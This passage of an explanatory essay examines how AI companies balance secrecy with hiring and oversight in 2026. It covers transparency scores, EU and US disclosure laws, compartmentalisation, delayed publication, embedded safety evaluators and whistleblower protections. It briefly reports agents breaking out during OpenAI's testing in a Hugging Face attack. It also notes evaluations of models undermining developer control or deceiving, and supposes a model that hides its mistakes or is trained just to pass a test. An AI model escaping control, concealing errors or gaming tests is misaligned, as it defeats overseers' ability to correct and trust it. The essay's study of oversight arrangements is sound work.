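The most plausible explanation is that the founders sincerely wanted to spread the benefits of AI and saw sharing the science as a temporary way to recruit people to build it. They were wrong to advertise the sharing much more prominently than its limits. A researcher who took a large pay cut in 2016 partly to support open science might have asked for different terms after reading Sutskever's email. A new project can avoid this by telling recruits at the start which work it expects to stop publishing, and when.

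### What companies disclose in late 2026

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index is still the broadest measure of disclosure. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. A new edition appears about once a year, but Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting the 2025 results as current in October 2026.

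Both changes partly reflect how the researchers collected the information. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and each company revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. In 2025 only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers also made some questions stricter. Still, scores fell for seven of the nine companies rated in both years. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports. Mistral, a French developer, lost 37 points and OpenAI lost 14.

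Meta and OpenAI had been the most transparent of the six companies the Index has covered from the beginning, but by 2025 they were the least transparent. The leading American developers now have similar scores near the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The three highest scorers, led by IBM with 95, sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

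The Index gives every question equal weight, so a company can raise its score as much by explaining its rules for users as by revealing its training compute. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much a competitor could learn, and looking at each kind of openness separately is more useful. The table combines the Index with Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's yearly report on AI.

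| Kind of openness | Usual practice |
|---|---|
| Abilities | Companies publish many test results, but often too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests |
| Methods and size | Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models |
| Training data | Companies disclose very little; none of 16 notable open-weight releases included a full account of its data |
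| Training code | Most developers keep it private |
| Weights | The four highest-scoring models in September 2026 were closed, and the next four were open |
| Safety work | Companies publish risk evaluations, but only some let outsiders test a model before release |

Chinese companies supply many of the open-weight models that people use. Mozilla found that eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to models made by different companies, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, since a large company can buy directly from OpenAI or Google. Mozilla also campaigns for open software, though it acknowledges in its report that closed models still lead in expert office work.

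A developer can release the weights of some models and withhold others. Mistral has released the weights of many models, but Wan and colleagues did not count it among the open developers because they classified each company by its flagship model. Meta, known for its open Llama models, replaced them with a new family called Muse in April 2026, and in August it released Muse Glimmer, a member of that family, with open weights. Mozilla wrote in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights, probably meaning Meta. It added that politicians in Washington had debated banning open-weight models and decided against it.

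Full openness is still possible with public money. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Like OpenAI before 2017, such a consortium doesn't have to protect a return for investors.

Companies can also share some things about a model and withhold others. OpenAI sells access to GPT-6 Astra but reserves its full cyber abilities for a small group. In October 2026 it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Mathematicians can check the proofs without knowing anything about the model, so the manuscripts are unusually good evidence of a secret model's ability. But the manuscripts alone don't show how many problems the model failed to solve, or how much computing it needed for the ones it solved.

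*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) observes that companies often defend such limits by appealing to safety, security or privacy. This defence is stronger for some secrets than for others. Restricting a model that can break into computers directly protects potential victims, but withholding information about how people use an ordinary chatbot protects the company's business more clearly than it protects the public.

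### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require companies to disclose some of what they used to disclose by choice. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public administration, traces the transparency duties for general-purpose models to Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a paper on how developers change their safety policies. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

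| Law | Start date | What the public can read | What officials learn privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones | A summary of the content used for training | Technical documentation on request, and serious incidents involving the most capable models |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large developers' safety frameworks, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
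| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers' safety frameworks | Serious safety incidents within 72 hours |

The European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. These rules require developers to give companies that build products on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do.

None of these laws requires a company to publish its weights or explain its training method to competitors. They mostly require selective disclosure, and the most sensitive information goes only to officials. California's rule on internal use is the most relevant to secret projects because it covers risks from models that customers have never seen. But officials receive only a summary of the developer's own assessment, so they still depend on the developer to look for those risks and describe them honestly.

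It is too early to tell how much the laws will change. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index than those that didn't, mainly because they disclosed more about things like their rules for users. They may already have been more open than the others before they signed.

California also lets a developer remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes. The developer must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years. Competitors can therefore see roughly what is being withheld, much as Soviet readers did when they compared two printings of the Smyth Report.

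## Which arrangements protect secrets and still let a project hire?

Disclosure laws leave an AI company free to decide which employees learn its methods, when it publishes them and, within limits, what its staff may tell outsiders. The team of twenty must make the same decisions if it wants to hire thirty more researchers without revealing its training method. It can divide its secrets among the staff, publish late, publish only its safety work, let outside experts examine everything in confidence, or allow staff to break confidentiality to report danger. Most companies combine several of these.

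### Telling staff only what they need

Compartmentalisation hides a project's secrets from most of its own employees. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, set out unusually precise rules for this in its 2022 *Information Hazard Policy*, which sorts projects into three levels. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only members of certain groups may know about a private one. Staff may discuss a public project with anyone.

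Each secret or private project has a document that lists who knows about it. An employee who wants to share a secret with a colleague asks the project leader, and then everyone already on the list can object. A coordinator, initially chief executive Connor Leahy, knows every secret and makes the final decision. Staff normally share secrets by talking, to limit written copies. The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, not information that would merely embarrass the company.

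Conjecture's staff could describe the public projects to an applicant and acknowledge that others existed. If asked directly about those, they were supposed to say that a policy prevented them from answering and explain why. An applicant would know what kind of employer Conjecture was, but might not know what the job involved. Conjecture also preferred not to hire people who found secrets hard to keep, though it conceded it couldn't reliably identify them in advance.

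The rules had other drawbacks. Conjecture expected secrecy to be stressful for young employees, many of them immigrants, who made most of their friends at work and mostly talked about their projects. It considered giving everyone some work they could discuss, partly because isolated people are more likely to leak. One reader of the policy warned that a busy coordinator could delay a project by months. Another noticed that everyone who knew a secret had to agree before it could be downgraded to private. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, five people will all agree 59% of the time, but twenty will only 12% of the time.

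Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar practice in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Anthropic discovers a way to make training more efficient, it tells only the employees who need to know. Many people could still leak one of these discoveries, but very few could leak them all.

OpenAI tightened its internal controls after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, meaning training a model on ChatGPT's outputs. Compartmentalisation can't prevent this, because a competitor can do it without help from an employee.

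The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes "information tenting", which gave employees access only to projects they were cleared for. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only people with clearance could discuss the work in shared offices. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person as saying, "You either had everything or nothing," and adds that OpenAI later refined the rules. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. All three articles draw on one Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people. Nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown.

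Compartments can also keep staff from noticing danger. Suppose a fault is obvious to anyone who knows both how a company trained a model and how the model behaved in a certain test. If 20 of the company's 200 researchers know about the training, and 20 picked at random from the same 200 know about the test, an average of only two people know both, and there is an 11% chance that nobody does. Oppenheimer accepted a greater risk of spying at Los Alamos so that his scientists could spot each other's mistakes.

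A company can reduce this danger by giving a small safety team access to every compartment. The team then becomes an attractive target for spies, and its members must be able to raise an alarm without first asking permission from the people whose project they are criticising.

### Publishing after a delay

A company can delay publication to keep a result from outsiders for a time. Applicants can still read its older papers, and its researchers can expect credit eventually. Google DeepMind, for example, holds some papers for six months.

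The right delay depends on how quickly the secret loses its value. Suppose exclusive use of a method is worth *V* a month, and in each month there is a chance *q* that a competitor finds the same method. The expected value of staying silent in month *t* is

*V*(1 − *q*)^(*t* − 1).

Meanwhile, the cost to the authors' careers rises as the gap in their publication record grows. If the cost in month *t* is *c* × *t*, the company should publish once this exceeds the value of another month's silence. With invented figures of $500,000 for *V*, 15% for *q* and $25,000 for *c*, the results are:

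| Month of waiting | Expected value of silence | Cost to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| 4 | $307,000 | $100,000 |
| 7 | $189,000 | $175,000 |
| 8 | $160,000 | $200,000 |

The best delay is seven months, which yields a total gain of about $1.56 million. Waiting a full year would reduce the gain to about $0.91 million. If the monthly chance of rediscovery were 30%, as it might be for a method close to published work, the best delay would be only four months.

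Delaying a paper can harm its authors, but that harm affects the company only if they can demand higher pay or leave. Otherwise, the company has an incentive to delay publication longer than calculated. A fixed publication date that managers can postpone only with a written reason gives researchers some protection. The company should also release a paper early if someone else publishes the same idea, because keeping it secret then protects nothing.

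In 1940, Breit's committee protected authors' claims to have been first. A company can do the same by publishing a hash of the finished paper. When the full paper appears, anyone can check that it matches the hash and so existed when the hash was published. This would prove that the authors had the idea by then, though other scientists might still give more credit to the group that shared it first.

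Delaying publication can work commercially but still fail as a safety measure. If the company tells no outsiders during the delay, only its own staff can build defences.

### Publishing safety work and withholding the rest

A company can also publish research that makes AI safer and withhold research that makes it more capable. OpenAI's 2018 charter moved in this direction. This arrangement helps a company recruit safety researchers, who can build a reputation and work with other laboratories. It does little to attract people who design faster training methods, because they can't publish their work.

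It also requires someone to decide which research is which. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from human preferences. People compared pairs of short clips of the AI's behaviour, and the AI learned to do more of what they preferred. The researchers wanted a safer way to give a system goals that nobody could write down exactly. In 2022, OpenAI used the same approach on language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method made models follow instructions better and also helped turn them into products that millions of people would use.

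The 2017 paper is hard to classify as only safety work or only capability work. Conjecture expected the same difficulty, since a researcher studying how to control AI may discover how to make it more powerful. In that case, Conjecture's policy allowed staff to split a secret project off from a public one. Staff could make a private project public only if all its members agreed and trusted outsiders strongly supported the change.

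A project can also publish only part of some papers. Suppose the team of twenty finds that its training method sometimes produces a model that hides its mistakes. The team could publish examples of this behaviour and a test for it, but withhold the method. Other developers could check their own models, but not the team's explanation of the cause. A careless developer might also train its model to pass the test without fixing the underlying problem.

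Both researchers and managers have reasons to misuse the distinction. A researcher who wants a paper can present a new training method as safety work. A manager who wants to suppress an embarrassing safety result can claim that publishing it would help competitors. Outside reviewers can catch both, but only if they can see the secret work.

### Letting outsiders examine the secrets

With confidential scrutiny, chosen experts see material withheld from the public and publish their conclusions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, so METR could also comment on what the public version left out. For an earlier review, METR received other internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees.

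These reviews relied on material that Anthropic chose to provide. Other outside tests usually took place shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may already have used the model internally for months. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. Apollo Research, which sells and publishes work on AI safety, stands to gain from wider access, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument. The agents broke out during OpenAI's own testing, so a test of the released model would have come too late to prevent it.

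The investigation of that attack also showed the limits of a short visit by outsiders. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days at OpenAI at first, and six in total after later visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Even so, their report revealed the scale of an attack that OpenAI had not noticed while it was happening.

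In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access". They had not settled who would pay the evaluators or what the evaluators could publish. Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gave the company time to fix problems before a report appeared (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Allowing time for repairs is as sensible here as it is for software flaws, but it needs a limit, or a company could delay a report by not finishing the repair.

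The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator that might lose a large contract has a reason to be lenient, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they do other significant business.

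METR got better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. It has encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

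Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during talks over publication, at least towards METR. But SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's permission to publish.

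On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of OpenAI's agreements. It draws on Reuters, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
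|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, privileged legal information or model architecture | Selected models and data; free conversation only with approved staff | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
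| Main limits on publication | Narrow redactions, but no veto | Redactions, and restrictions on using what staff say | Redactions, and no results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |

Transluce said its access was not "employee-like". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees could help outsiders find their blind spots, but only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet existed for this work, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

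The rule on conversations is particularly restrictive. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent evidence, such as the system's logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but it lets the company keep a true statement out of the report if no record exists.

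Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the assessors but concluded, fairly, that OpenAI had not yet kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones found that even METR's assessment at OpenAI would be narrower than METR had proposed. The assessment will concentrate on a single training run, the company's largest of its kind. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, which may make models safer but is closer to consulting than to an audit.

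Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the most serious gap for anyone worried about secret development, because it bars public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give its complete report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over OpenAI will read the findings. But that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the agreement doesn't promise the report to any government. There are useful protections, since Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refused.

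An embedded team adds little to the risk of a leak. If each of six evaluators had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, the figure invented earlier, the chance of a leak from the team would be about 0.6%. A company may worry more about what evaluators remember after they leave, especially since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols address this with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

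The arrangement could also help with hiring, because a candidate who can't see a company's research could still read an independent judgement of its safety claims. This works only if the evaluators can publish unfavourable findings. Transluce's pilot will end in January 2027 at the earliest, and Apollo's will last longer, so their reports can't yet show how OpenAI uses its right to request redactions.

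### Confidentiality with a right to warn

Almost every AI company asks its staff to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement protects methods without hiding them from colleagues, and most applicants expect one. It becomes dangerous when it also stops people from reporting a hazard.

OpenAI's agreements went much further than protecting methods. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he believed the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees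 from their promises.

Such a promise mostly protects the company's reputation, by making an employee's pay depend on silence. It does little to protect a training method, which an ordinary confidentiality agreement already covers. A recruit who knows about the promise should value the shares less, because they come with a condition.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they feared did not involve breaking the law. They asked companies not to ban criticism about risk, to support a culture that accepts open criticism, and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish employees who made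 confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. They accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to act. Contracts can't remove this protection. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report violations of the act.

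SB 53's protections have large gaps. They cover only staff responsible for safety, so they exclude an accountant or cooling engineer who learns of a danger by accident, although more general laws may protect them. They also don't protect someone who goes to a journalist. And the law applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. If the team of twenty ran its 10,000 chips for 150 days at 40% of their top speed, it would use about half that amount, so the law wouldn't protect its staff.

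A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how unclear the limits can be. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said a manager had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had not told him what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. He and his colleagues said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

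OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of clear rules on sensitive information, including a breach that the researchers' public letter didn't mention. They denied that anyone was fired for raising concerns. OpenAI didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz expected the firings to make staff more cautious whatever the reason for them.

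That caution matters for embedded evaluators, who depend on employees to tell them where to look. SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who told METR too much, because METR is neither an authority nor part of the company. A company could reduce this risk by giving staff a written list of what they may tell evaluators and naming someone who must decide unclear cases within a day or two. A reader of Conjecture's policy similarly suggested approving a set of statements in advance, so that employees wouldn't have to judge under pressure what an answer might reveal.

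A project gives up very little secrecy if its rules let staff report danger to officials, since an official can receive a warning without passing a training method to a competitor. An exception that allows public statements reveals more, but it also works when officials ignore the warning.

### Who each arrangement serves

| Arrangement | Recruits | Investors | Officials | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
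| Compartmentalisation | Learn little before joining, and perhaps little about other teams afterwards | Get better protection for methods, but possibly slower work | Gain nothing, and staff may know too little to warn them | Gains nothing |
| Delayed publication | Can read older work and expect credit later | Keep the advantage for a limited time | Learn late unless the company briefs them | Learns late |
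| Publishing only safety work | Safety researchers can build a reputation; most others can't | Keep the valuable methods secret | Get warnings and tests they can use | Learns about dangers but can't check every explanation |
| Embedded evaluators | Can read an independent view of the company's safety | Can do the same, at a small risk of leaks | Can read the public report, but may not see the full one | Gets conclusions with parts missing |
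| Confidentiality with exceptions for danger | Can join without promising to hide a hazard | Keep ordinary trade secrets protected | Can receive warnings from inside | Benefits if officials act, or if the exception allows public statements |
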